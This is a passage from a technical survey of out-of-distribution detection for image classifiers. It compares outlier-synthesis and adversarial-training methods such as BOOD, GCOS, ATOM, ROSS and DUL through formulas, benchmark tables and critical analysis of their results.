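The first term lowers the logit of the true class, which is what ASCOOD does in its subtraction test. The second term raises the logits of all classes in proportion to their probabilities. BOOD applies this gradient to an image's features instead of its pixels, and a diffusion model then draws a new picture. The procedure of Liao and colleagues has five steps:

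1. Train an encoder to place the features z of each image close to the embedding of its class name, the list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder produces for that name. The predicted class is the one with the closest name.
2. For every training image, repeat z ← z + α·sign(∇_z ℓ), with α = 0.015, until the predicted class changes or the program has taken K = 100 steps. The number of steps measures the distance to the decision boundary.
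3. Keep the r = 5% of features with the fewest steps.
4. Move these features until the predicted class changes, then take c = 2 further steps.
5. Put each result in place of the class name's embedding in the prompt "A picture of [class]", and let Stable Diffusion draw the image.

This yields 1,000 pictures for each of 100 classes. A separate network trains on the real and the generated images together. Its familiarity score comes from the energy of the logits f_k,

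$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

which is low when at least one logit is high. A small network φ turns the energy into a score, and with s for the logistic function, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}-\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\log s(\phi(E(x)))+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\log\big[1-s(\phi(E(\tilde x)))\big]\right)$$

The weight β is 2.5 for CIFAR100 and 1 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Unlike ASCOOD, BOOD creates its outliers once, against the encoder, so they do not adapt to the weaknesses of the network trained on them.

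Liao and colleagues compared BOOD with earlier methods on CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100. The unknown images were scenes and textures, plus house numbers for CIFAR100 and plants and animals for ImageNet-100. The table gives averages.

| Method | CIFAR100, FPR95 | CIFAR100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 80.2% | 76.5% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
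| VOS | 74.0% | 79.5% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.4% |

Dream-OOD is the most informative comparison because it also uses Stable Diffusion. It picks features that are unlikely under the training distribution, without searching for a decision boundary. BOOD's FPR95 is 30 points lower than Dream-OOD's on CIFAR100 but only 3 points lower on ImageNet-100, where Dream-OOD does slightly better on one of the four sets of unknown images. Both methods take close to 17 hours, including 7.5 hours to generate the images. Accuracy on the known classes changed by about a point or less compared with ordinary training.

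In an ablation on CIFAR100, Liao and colleagues chose the starting features at random and moved them across the boundary. FPR95 was 44.3%, no better than Dream-OOD. Starting from the features nearest the boundary lowered it to 10.7%. In both versions, the outliers should end up about the same number of steps past a boundary, so their closeness to it cannot explain the difference. A feature that moves a long way may pick up changes unrelated to the class, causing the diffusion model to generate an odd image.

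ASCOOD and BOOD share four test sets of unknown images for CIFAR100 and two for ImageNet-100. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, as reported in the method's own paper.

| Known classes | Unknown images | ASCOOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 33.5% / 89.9% | 5.4% / 98.4% |
| CIFAR100 | Scenes (iSUN) | 1.9% / 99.4% | 0.2% / 99.9% |
| CIFAR100 | Textures | 53.1% / 87.0% | 5.1% / 98.7% |
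| CIFAR100 | Scenes (Places365) | 54.3% / 81.9% | 40.6% / 90.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 18.1% / 95.7% | 18.3% / 96.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 25.2% / 94.4% | 51.9% / 85.4% |

BOOD does better on CIFAR100, where it uses a larger network and an image generator trained on outside data, and where ASCOOD shuffles pixels instead of following the gradient. On ImageNet-100, the only dataset in the table where both methods use gradients, they tie on plants and animals, and ASCOOD does much better on textures. The two papers' FPR95 figures for Dream-OOD on these two image sets differ by 7 to 10 points, so only the gap on textures is large enough to be meaningful.

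### What lies across the boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the known classes from one another but doesn't mark where the known classes end. In a two-class problem such as Waterbirds, any feature that leaves the waterbird side is on the landbird side, and if it moves far enough past the boundary, the picture should show an ordinary landbird. Training the model to reject that picture is the first of the two errors.

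The problem shows up in the energy score. An image with logits of 5 for its own class and 3 for another has an energy of −5.13. At the boundary, where both logits are 4, the energy rises to −4.69, so the feature looks slightly less familiar to the model. If the feature keeps moving until the logits are 3 and 5, the energy returns to −5.13, and the feature looks as familiar as the original.

The number of extra steps, c, therefore has to fall within a narrow range. Liao and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 and got the best results with 2. They note that too few steps may leave the feature close to its own class and too many may push it into another, and their images gradually turn into different classes as c grows. They use one value for all classes, although the gap between a bicycle and a motorcycle is surely smaller than the gap between a bicycle and a whale. They suggest adapting c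 automatically as future work.

Even the right number of steps does not guarantee an outlier. Some boundaries run through empty regions of feature space, and a picture generated there may show a creature that is neither of two known animals. Others run between classes that overlap, such as two similar kinds of tree, and a point on the boundary may be an ordinary tree that is hard to name. Liao and colleagues also warn that the classifier can be wrong about features unlike any it trained on, so the change of prediction may come too early or too late. A program could reduce these errors by checking each finished picture with an independent model and discarding those that match a known class, but BOOD does not do this.

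The benchmarks don't test this weakness much. Textures and house numbers are so unlike CIFAR100's animals and vehicles that a detector can reject them even if some of the outliers it was trained on were valid class members. Held-out car models or dog breeds would be a harder test of BOOD.

### Outliers without an adversarial search

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), a 2022 method, makes outliers without an attack or an image generator. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, samples points from the distribution's tails, and trains with the same energy-based outlier loss as BOOD. The samples are unlikely under the fitted distribution, but if a class does not have a Gaussian shape, some may fall among its real members and others in irrelevant parts of the feature space.

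Karzanov and Detyniecki's own method, GCOS, replaces the Gaussian samples with points in directions where the class hardly varies. For each class, it finds the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular directions v_i with variances λ_i. It sets aside the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance and moves away from the class mean μ along one of the others, v_j:

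$$z_{\text{out}}=\mu\pm\alpha v_j$$

To choose α, GCOS measures how unusual a point is with the Mahalanobis score, which divides the squared movement in each direction by the variance there:

$$S(z)=\sum_i\frac{\big((z-\mu)\cdot v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The full formula adds a small constant to each variance. The method computes this score for a held-out set of training images and requires the outlier's score to fall between their 95th and 99th percentiles, so the limits adapt to each class. If these percentiles are 9 and 16, then in a direction with a variance of 0.04, α must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, because 0.6²/0.04 = 9 and 0.8²/0.04 = 16.

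This range is meant to rule out both errors, but it is further from the data than the percentiles suggest. If the 128 features of the network in the main experiments followed a Gaussian distribution, the 95th percentile of the score would be about 155. A real image reaches such a score by being slightly unusual in many directions, but the outlier deviates in only one, so it has to be about 12.5 standard deviations from the mean. Such points are very unlikely to be valid members of the class. It is less clear whether they resemble real unknown images, and nobody can check by eye because the points are not decoded into pictures.

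GCOS trains with a loss that requires outliers to score as stranger than known images by a margin. (The strangeness score printed in the paper is the negative of the energy, up to weights on the classes. Taken literally, the loss would make known images look less familiar than the outliers. The code presumably has the sign right, since detection works.)

Karzanov and Detyniecki emphasise unknown classes that resemble the known ones, but only two of their four main tests, on dog breeds and eye diseases, have new classes. In the third, the "unknown" images are known digits in new colours, which is covariate shift. In the fourth, they are damaged examples of known industrial products. Two further comparisons use CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with one supplying the known classes and the other the unknown ones. The table gives AUROC.

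| Known classes | Unknown classes | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dog breeds | 5 other breeds | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Stages of diabetic eye disease | Other eye diseases | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 76.5% | 72.5% |

Over five training runs, GCOS averaged 97.4% on dogs and 76.6% on eye diseases. Both averages are lower than these headline figures, and GCOS no longer leads on dogs. The dog test may also be very small, since the FPR95 values for VOS, GCOS and the diffusion methods are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of 20 unknown images. GCOS still leads by six points on eye diseases, but the images of the other diseases come from a different collection, so a detector could partly rely on differences between cameras.

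On the CIFAR datasets, VOS beats GCOS by four to five points, whichever dataset supplies the known classes. When Karzanov and Detyniecki trained on GCOS outliers with the VOS loss, AUROC was 83.6% with CIFAR10 as the known classes and 76.1% with CIFAR100. The choice of loss therefore explains most of the gap with CIFAR100, but only about a quarter of it with CIFAR10. Placing the outliers more carefully brought no gain over Gaussian samples in either case.

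In Regmi's experiments on similar classes, VOS beat the top-class probability for aircraft but did slightly worse than it for cars. ASCOOD, which adds a gradient, beat VOS by more than four AUROC points on both. This is the clearest advantage for an adversarial method over a non-adversarial one on closely related classes, and it comes from the setting where the perturbed images are most likely to be valid members of their class.

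## Making collected outliers harder to reject

ASCOOD and BOOD make their outliers from the training images. A developer who can collect photographs of other things can train on those instead, but they will differ from the unknown objects that the system meets in use, as Regmi's car photographs differed from the bird-free scenes in the Waterbirds test. One response is to alter each collected outlier until the detector finds it familiar, then train the detector to reject the altered version:

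$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{out}}(\theta;z+\delta)\Big]$$

The outlier loss ℓ_out is high when the model treats its input as in-distribution, δ is the perturbation added to the outlier z, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. The inner optimisation usually uses PGD.

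The adversarial search can change both the content and the style of an outlier because it has no class label to preserve. For example, an image of a car is still an outlier for Waterbirds after the perturbation. The rejection target becomes wrong only if the perturbed image shows a known class.

Ordinary outlier exposure leaves a detector vulnerable to such perturbations, because small changes to many pixel values add up. In a linear detector with 3,072 weights of average size 0.05, changing every pixel value of a car photograph by 8/255 can raise the probability of "known" from 5% to 86%. Training on the altered car should prevent that, but it may or may not also help the detector reject an unaltered photograph of an empty lake.

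### ACET starts from noise

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) was an early version of this objective. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. As almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. Far from the data such a network is linear, so if two class scores differ by 1 at some point (73% confidence), multiplying that input by ten makes them differ by about 10 (99.995%).

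ACET's outliers were slightly blurred noise images, half made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise. For each one, a 40-step PGD search raises the model's highest class probability, and training then lowers it. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3, about 77 of 255 brightness levels. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but it only turns noise into other noise. Hein and colleagues point out that if the outliers overlapped with the known data, the search could produce a real member of a known class, but this is very unlikely for noise.

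They compared ACET with ordinary training and with training on unperturbed noise. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR10 as the known classes.

| Unknown images | Ordinary training | Unperturbed noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
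| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise perturbed to look familiar | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |

The adversarial search was essential against perturbed noise but made almost no difference on natural unknown images. Even the large gain on house numbers came mainly from the noise rather than the search. The search helped more when house numbers were the known classes, lowering FPR95 on CIFAR10 images from 20.9% to 14.0%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unknown images are structurally similar to the known ones.

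ACET also moved the problem described in the theorem further from the training data, but did not remove it. For the CIFAR10 model, noise had to be multiplied by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1 without ACET.

### ATOM chooses the outliers first

Most photographs in a large collection are easy to reject, and training on them teaches the detector little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore select outliers before perturbing them. Their classifier has an extra output for "unknown", whose probability serves as the OOD score. Each training epoch has three steps:

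1. Draw 400,000 images from the collection and sort them by OOD score, with the most familiar-looking first.
2. Skip a fraction q of the list and keep the next 100,000 images.
3. Train on the known images and the selected outliers, using PGD to perturb half of each batch.

Skipping the first fraction q of the sorted list helps exclude images of known classes from the collection. Chen and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and these come first in the list. For CIFAR100, starting at the top (q = 0) gave an FPR95 of 44.4% on natural unknown images, compared with 32.3% for q = 0.5, the value chosen by validation. For a collection with fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 worked best.

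Chen and colleagues also tested selection and perturbation separately. They attacked only the unknown test images, using 40 PGD steps and changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. For a fair comparison, they retrained ACET using photographs as outliers and keeping the same limit. The table gives FPR95, averaged over six sets of unknown images.

| Training | CIFAR10, natural | CIFAR10, attacked | CIFAR100, natural | CIFAR100, attacked |
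|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100% |
| ACET with photographs | 12.3% | 74.5% | 50.9% | 76.3% |
| Random outliers, perturbed | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Selected outliers, unperturbed | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100% |
| Selected outliers, perturbed (ATOM) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Perturbing the outliers is necessary for resisting attacks, since without it the detector accepts nearly every attacked image. It helps much less with natural unknown images. Perturbing selected outliers lowers FPR95 by 0.2 points on CIFAR10 and 4.6 on CIFAR100, whereas adding selection to perturbed outliers lowers it by 1.0 and 19.2. The figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

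The choice of collection mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with a reduced-size version of ImageNet, FPR95 on natural images for CIFAR100 fell from 32.3% to 15.5% with ATOM and from 49.2% to 18.5% with plain outlier exposure. Better photographs therefore lowered FPR95 by about 31 points for plain outlier exposure, leaving ATOM 3 points ahead. On CIFAR10, however, ATOM's FPR95 rose from 1.7% to 4.1% with the new collection.

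Resistance to pixel attacks carried over only partly to other changes. In another test, the attacker applied 75 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, to each unknown image and kept the most familiar-looking result. On CIFAR10, ATOM accepted 25.3% of these images, compared with 30.6% for the version without perturbation. On CIFAR100, ATOM accepted 93.2%.

Chen and colleagues support the selection step with a theorem about known data that follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. If the gap between known and unknown data grows as d^(1/8), selected outliers reduce the number of known examples needed from around d^(3/4) to around d^(1/2). For d = 10,000, that is a reduction from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, in the general case the number of outliers required grows as the exponential of √d, which is more than any collection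 could supply for d = 10,000. The requirement becomes modest only if the useful outliers surround the known data evenly.

### Perturbing the weights or the whole distribution

Two methods from 2023 more directly address the difference between collected outliers and those a model meets in use. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) perturbs the model's weights instead of the outliers. If a layer multiplies its input by 2, an outlier with the value 3 produces 6. Raising the weight to 2.2 produces 6.6, as if the outlier had been 3.3. Changing the weights therefore implicitly changes every outlier, without a search over pixels.

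The method chooses the weight perturbation by multiplying the model's outputs by a dummy number σ, as IRM does, and searching for weights at which the outlier loss is most sensitive to σ near 1. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is lowest when their probabilities are equal. Its derivative with respect to σ is 1.93 when the model is 98% confident about an outlier, 0.23 at 73% and zero at 50%. The search therefore favours weights that would make the model overconfident about outliers.

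After a warm-up period, the program repeats this search for each batch and keeps a moving average of the normalised perturbations. It computes the outlier loss with the perturbed weights and the ordinary classification loss with the unperturbed ones, then updates the unperturbed weights to lower both. The finished detector uses no perturbation.

The other method, distributional augmentation, applies ADA's worst-case argument to the outliers by training against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the collected set. It fixes ρ and adjusts the penalty γ to match, whereas ADA fixes γ. It searches over an outlier's internal features because searching over pixels is slow and easily gets stuck.

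Its main theoretical result concerns natural unknown images. Let W be the distance between the collected outliers and the real unknowns, and let L be the most that the outlier loss can change per unit of distance. Then

$$\text{loss on real unknowns}\;\le\;\text{worst loss within }\rho\;+\;L\max(W-\rho,\,0)$$

up to an error from the limited number of samples. If the real unknowns are at distance 5 and ρ is 2, the second term is 3L. At ρ = 5 it disappears. For a fixed model, enlarging ρ up to W can't loosen the bound, because the worst loss grows by at most L per unit.

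But a developer doesn't know W, and a radius large enough to reach every unknown class may also reach the known ones. The model is then trained to both accept and reject the same images, so the worst-case loss stays high and the bound guarantees little. Neither method searches for the pixel changes an attacker would use, so success on natural images from unknown classes would not establish resistance to attack.

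### ATOM under other attacks

An attacker can also perturb a known image so that the detector rejects it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) counts this as a detection error too. The paper retests ATOM and ATD, which trains a discriminator on perturbed versions of both known images and outliers. Both methods used food photographs as outliers.

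Li and colleagues' own method, SaGD, needs no outliers. It trains on perturbed known images labelled with their original classes, and scores a test image by its distance to nearby training images in feature space. Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that changes sharply as the weights change, so SaGD uses an optimiser that favours weights around which the loss changes little.

The five test attacks each took 10 steps and had a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC. The averages cover the unattacked condition and all five attacks.

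| Method | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, average | CIFAR100, clean | CIFAR100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 23.6% / 88.2% | 56.1% / 79.1% | 72.8% / 79.3% | 76.8% / 80.1% |
| ATD | 27.5% / 94.2% | 42.6% / 87.4% | 63.0% / 82.9% | 67.6% / 77.4% |
| SaGD | 22.5% / 95.8% | 27.7% / 94.8% | 50.9% / 87.3% | 49.9% / 87.6% |

ATOM's clean FPR95 on CIFAR10 is 23.6% here, compared with 1.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The networks and some of the test sets differ, but the food images are also a much narrower collection of outliers than Tiny Images, so ATOM's good results may depend on having suitable outliers.

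SaGD's robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. On CIFAR100, the PGD attack lowered its FPR95 from 50.9% to 48.3%, which improved detection. An attacker who targeted the detection score could avoid this by leaving the image unchanged. The attacks come from a standard toolbox for changing a classifier's predicted class. An attack on SaGD's distance score would be a harder test.

An ablation on CIFAR10 again shows that resistance to attack can improve while ordinary detection gets worse. With a standard optimiser, adding perturbed images to SaGD's training lowered FPR95 under PGD from 82.5% to 30.9% but raised it on clean images from 21.6% to 30.3%. With the sharpness-aware optimiser, adding them barely changed FPR95 on clean images (from 22.8% to 22.5%).

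### Smoothing the score of a finished model

ATOM and SaGD both require adversarial training. In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed ROSS, which works with a model that has already been trained. For each test image, ROSS makes 25 copies with random Gaussian noise, computes an existing familiarity score for each copy, and takes the median m. It also computes the median absolute deviation d, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

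$$S=\min(t,m)+\max(0,\,m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

where t is the value of m that 95% of held-out known images exceed, and λ is 0.05. With t = 0.6 and m = 0.8, the final score is 1.8 if d is 0.01 and 1.0 if d is 0.05. The bonus reflects the assumption that scores for known images are more stable under noise. Images with a median below t get no bonus, since some unknown images have stable but low scores.

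The bonus can't move an image's score across the threshold t, so at t ROSS accepts exactly the same images as the median alone. FPR95 should therefore barely change, and on CIFAR100 it is 69.5% for both. But on CIFAR10, Stoica and colleagues report an improvement from 53.8% to 45.8%. If the code follows the formula, the held-out threshold must have been too low for the test set, and part of the gain may depend on that mismatch.

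Stoica and colleagues attacked known images to make them look unfamiliar and, separately, unknown images to make them look familiar. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR10 for ROSS with GEN, a base score computed from the class probabilities. Noise is the standard deviation of the random values added to each pixel.

| Noise | Clean | Known attacked, 2/255 | Unknown attacked, 2/255 | Known attacked, 8/255 | Unknown attacked, 8/255 |
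|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Without smoothing, GEN scored 26.0% and 3.5% under the two stronger attacks. ROSS improves greatly on this, and at the recommended noise of 0.1 it protects almost equally well whether the known or the unknown images are attacked. PRO, an earlier method that perturbs each test image to lower its score, protects much less evenly. With another base score, fDBD, it reached 54.1% when the known images were attacked at 8/255 but only 19.6% when the unknown ones were.

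On clean images, raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers AUROC by 6.4 points and increases FPR95 from 32.2% to 45.8%, although Stoica and colleagues call the loss minimal. The protection is also weak. At 8/255, ROSS still accepts 88% of attacked unknown images on CIFAR10, and its AUROC on CIFAR100 is about 44% in both directions, which is worse than guessing.

Even these figures may overstate ROSS's robustness, because the attacks targeted the base score instead of the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues found that an adaptive attack on ROSS itself was weaker, but they report it only for CIFAR10 with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255. They did not test ATOM, and acknowledge that adversarially trained detectors may still do better against stronger attacks.

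ROSS adds little computing time on small images. The 25 copies fit into one batch, so scoring a CIFAR10 image took 11.4 milliseconds, compared with 9.6 for the simplest base score. The extra time could be much greater for larger images, which would leave less spare capacity on the graphics card. Using five copies would reduce the extra time, and it gave nearly the same AUROC under attack.

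## Training one model both to generalise and to reject

A system in use meets unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar objects in the same stream of images. Tamang and colleagues therefore call for models that cope with both kinds of shift at once. The obvious way to train one is to put both kinds of synthetic sample into a single loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]+\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x_s,y)]+\lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x_o)\Big]$$

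Here x_s is a style-shifted copy of x, x_o is an outlier, K is the number of classes, and λ_s and λ_o are weights. The first term is low when the model classifies the original images correctly, and the second is low when it still does so after a change of style. The third is the outlier-exposure loss, which is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, this loss is 2.30 when each class gets 10%, and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each.

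The HOOD experiments used a separate model for each task, and ASCOOD uses only the first and third terms. The experiments below that measure both abilities in one model use collected or unlabelled images as outliers, so they test the third term more than they test adversarial samples.

### When a known object looks like an outlier

Suppose a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles, including trucks, trains on photographs of tractors as outliers. If its last hidden layer gives a truck in heavy snow the same features as a tractor, the model gives both images the same class probabilities. The second term of the loss is lowest when the truck image gets 100% for "truck", and the third is lowest when the tractor image gets 10% for each class. With equal weights and equal numbers of both images, the loss is lowest at 55% for "truck" and 5% for each other class, which leaves the model underconfident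 on the truck and overconfident on the tractor.

If the style-shifted samples don't include snow, only the tractors influence the prediction for these features, and the predicted probability of every class moves towards 10%. Accuracy may not fall, because 10.9% for "truck" and 9.9% for each of the other classes still gives the right label. But a little noise can change the label when the lead is this small.

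The conflict disappears if the network learns features that separate the two images, but ordinary training may not produce them. In an experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a ResNet-18 learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, an unknown class, overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training on dogs as outliers would encourage the network to learn features that separate them from cats, but until it learned them, the loss would also lower its confidence on cats.

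### The sensitive-robust theorem

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that this conflict affects most detectors and call it the sensitive-robust dilemma. For detectors that use the top-class probability, they prove

$$\mathrm{GError}_{\text{cov}}(f)\;\ge\; C-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sem}}\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f)-\log K}\;-\;2\,d_{\mathcal F}(P_{\text{cov}},P_{\text{sem}})$$

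- The left side is the average cross-entropy loss of the classifier f on covariate-shifted images.
- L_reg is the outlier-exposure loss on images of unknown classes at test time. Its minimum is log K, so the square root is zero when the model gives every class the same probability.
- The distance d compares the two kinds of shifted data. Take any two models from the family F, measure how much their class probabilities differ on average on covariate-shifted images, and subtract the same quantity for unknown images. The largest result over all pairs of models is d.
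- The theorem leaves the constant C unspecified, but the proof gives its value. If every image has one certain label and some model in the family can give equal probabilities to everything, C is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes.

If L_reg exceeds its minimum by 0.02 on every unknown image and d is 0.1, the bound is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct class is at most 67%. If the excess is 0.5 instead, the bound is −0.4, which rules out nothing because cross-entropy is never negative.

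Better detection raises this lower bound, but the actual loss need not rise with it. If a model's loss is 0.6, the bound can increase from −0.4 to 0.4 while the loss stays the same. The bound also applies to cross-entropy, not accuracy. Even when the bound is at its maximum of 0.8, a model can label every image correctly while giving the correct class a probability of 45% on each one.

The distance d limits the theorem further. Suppose the family contains a network with both abilities, which gives 100% to the right class on every covariate-shifted image and 10% to each class on every unknown image. The predictions of a network that gives 10% to each class on every image differ from these by 0.9 in total variation distance on the covariate-shifted images and match them on the unknown ones, so d is at least 0.9 and the bound is at most −1. The theorem therefore cannot rule out success at both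 tasks if a network in the family could achieve it. It is informative only if the whole family has trouble treating the two kinds of image differently.

Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because some unknown images closely resemble known ones, and show pairs of similar photographs. They do not estimate d, and a few similar pairs cannot establish that it is small, because d depends on averages over all the images and on everything the networks could learn.

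Detectors based on the energy score are not explicitly trained to assign outliers equal class probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues expect a similar effect. Raising an outlier's energy lowers each logit in proportion to its class probability. The largest logit falls fastest, so the probabilities even out.

### How much accuracy the detectors lose

Zhang and colleagues tested the conflict by measuring both abilities in the same models. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with ImageNet-RC, a reduced-size version of ImageNet, as the outliers. To test generalisation, they added Gaussian noise to the ordinary test images. To test detection, they used six sets of unknown images, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They averaged the results over five runs.

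| Training | CIFAR10, noisy accuracy | CIFAR10, FPR95 | CIFAR100, noisy accuracy | CIFAR100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outliers | 87.4% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| Energy loss | 79.0% | 3.6% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| POEM | 78.9% | 3.3% | 42.2% | 9.9% |
| DPN | 85.5% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% | 56.3% | 12.5% |

POEM selects outliers close to the known data, and DPN trains a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. DUL is Zhang and colleagues' own method. On noisy images, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on CIFAR10, and POEM lowered it by almost 14 on CIFAR100. No method lost more than 3 points on clean images, so a test on those alone would not have shown most of the loss.

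The size of the loss is less certain than the table suggests. In another experiment with the same data, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the outlier term. At the weight used for the main comparison, the error of outlier exposure on noisy images was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% in the main results. This was 9 points worse than with no outlier term, instead of 15. A very small weight brought most of the benefit in detection. Raising the weight from zero to 0.0005 lowered FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error by 4 points. A further thousandfold increase lowered FPR95 only to 5.6% and raised the error by another 5 points.

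The results also depend on the choice of outliers. With TIN-597, another collection of photographs, outlier exposure lost 6.8 points on noisy CIFAR10 images instead of 14.8, but DPN lost 8.1 instead of 1.8. In a test with 15 kinds of corruption, outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC raised the error under glass blur, which distorts an image like frosted glass, from 42% to 82%. The error fell slightly under reduced contrast. Under JPEG compression, it rose from 18.6% to 21.4% with ImageNet-RC and to 41.3% with TIN-597.

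A network may learn to recognise a collection of outliers by its style, which could explain the uneven losses. ImageNet-RC contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including many dog breeds and bird species, and CIFAR10 also has classes for dogs and birds. The model has to be certain about the dogs in CIFAR10 but uncertain about those in ImageNet-RC, and it can do this by relying on traces of resizing or compression. A corruption that leaves similar traces on a known object would then make the object look like an outlier.

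Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They used 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and the other 800 as outliers, so both came from the same source. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under corruption by only 0.1 points, but it also improved detection less, reducing FPR95 from 58.2% to 53.6%. The network and image size differ from those in the CIFAR experiments, so the shared source may not be the reason. If the explanation is right, content-shifted samples should cause less conflict than collected photographs, provided they keep the style of the training images. Comparing the two kinds of outlier in otherwise identical models would test this.

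Rising uncertainty may not be the only cause either. On covariate-shifted CIFAR10 images, training with the energy loss raised average prediction entropy from 0.11 to 1.05 with ImageNet-RC, but only to 0.14 with TIN-597. Accuracy on noisy images still fell by 3.7 points in the latter case. Unless the two measurements used very different images, the training must also have damaged features that the classifier needs.

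*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a loss of similar size. Its experiment compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure on TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on MNIST digits. It reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images also fell markedly, whereas it changed by only 0.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with TIN-597. Some of the loss under shift may therefore come from a generally weaker classifier. The paper advises developers to choose deliberately between generalising and detecting, but its experiment covers only one way of training on outliers.

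### Decoupled uncertainty learning

Zhang and colleagues designed decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) to avoid choosing between generalisation and detection. Its network outputs the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The prediction for class k is the mean, α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict 90% for the first class, but the standard deviation around that figure is 3 percentage points for the first pair and 9 for the second. The classifier uses the mean, and the detector uses the spread, measured by the distribution's differential entropy h, so DUL does not train the network to predict equal class probabilities on outliers.

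DUL starts from a finished classifier and trains it further. In the form used for most of the experiments, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\lambda\max(0,\,h_0+m-h)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\big]$$

where h₀ and p₀ are the spread and the prediction before this further training, m is the required increase in spread, and λ and γ are weights. If the original classifier calls a tractor a truck with 86% probability, it may keep doing so as long as the distribution around that prediction becomes wider. A truck in snow with the same features then keeps its label.

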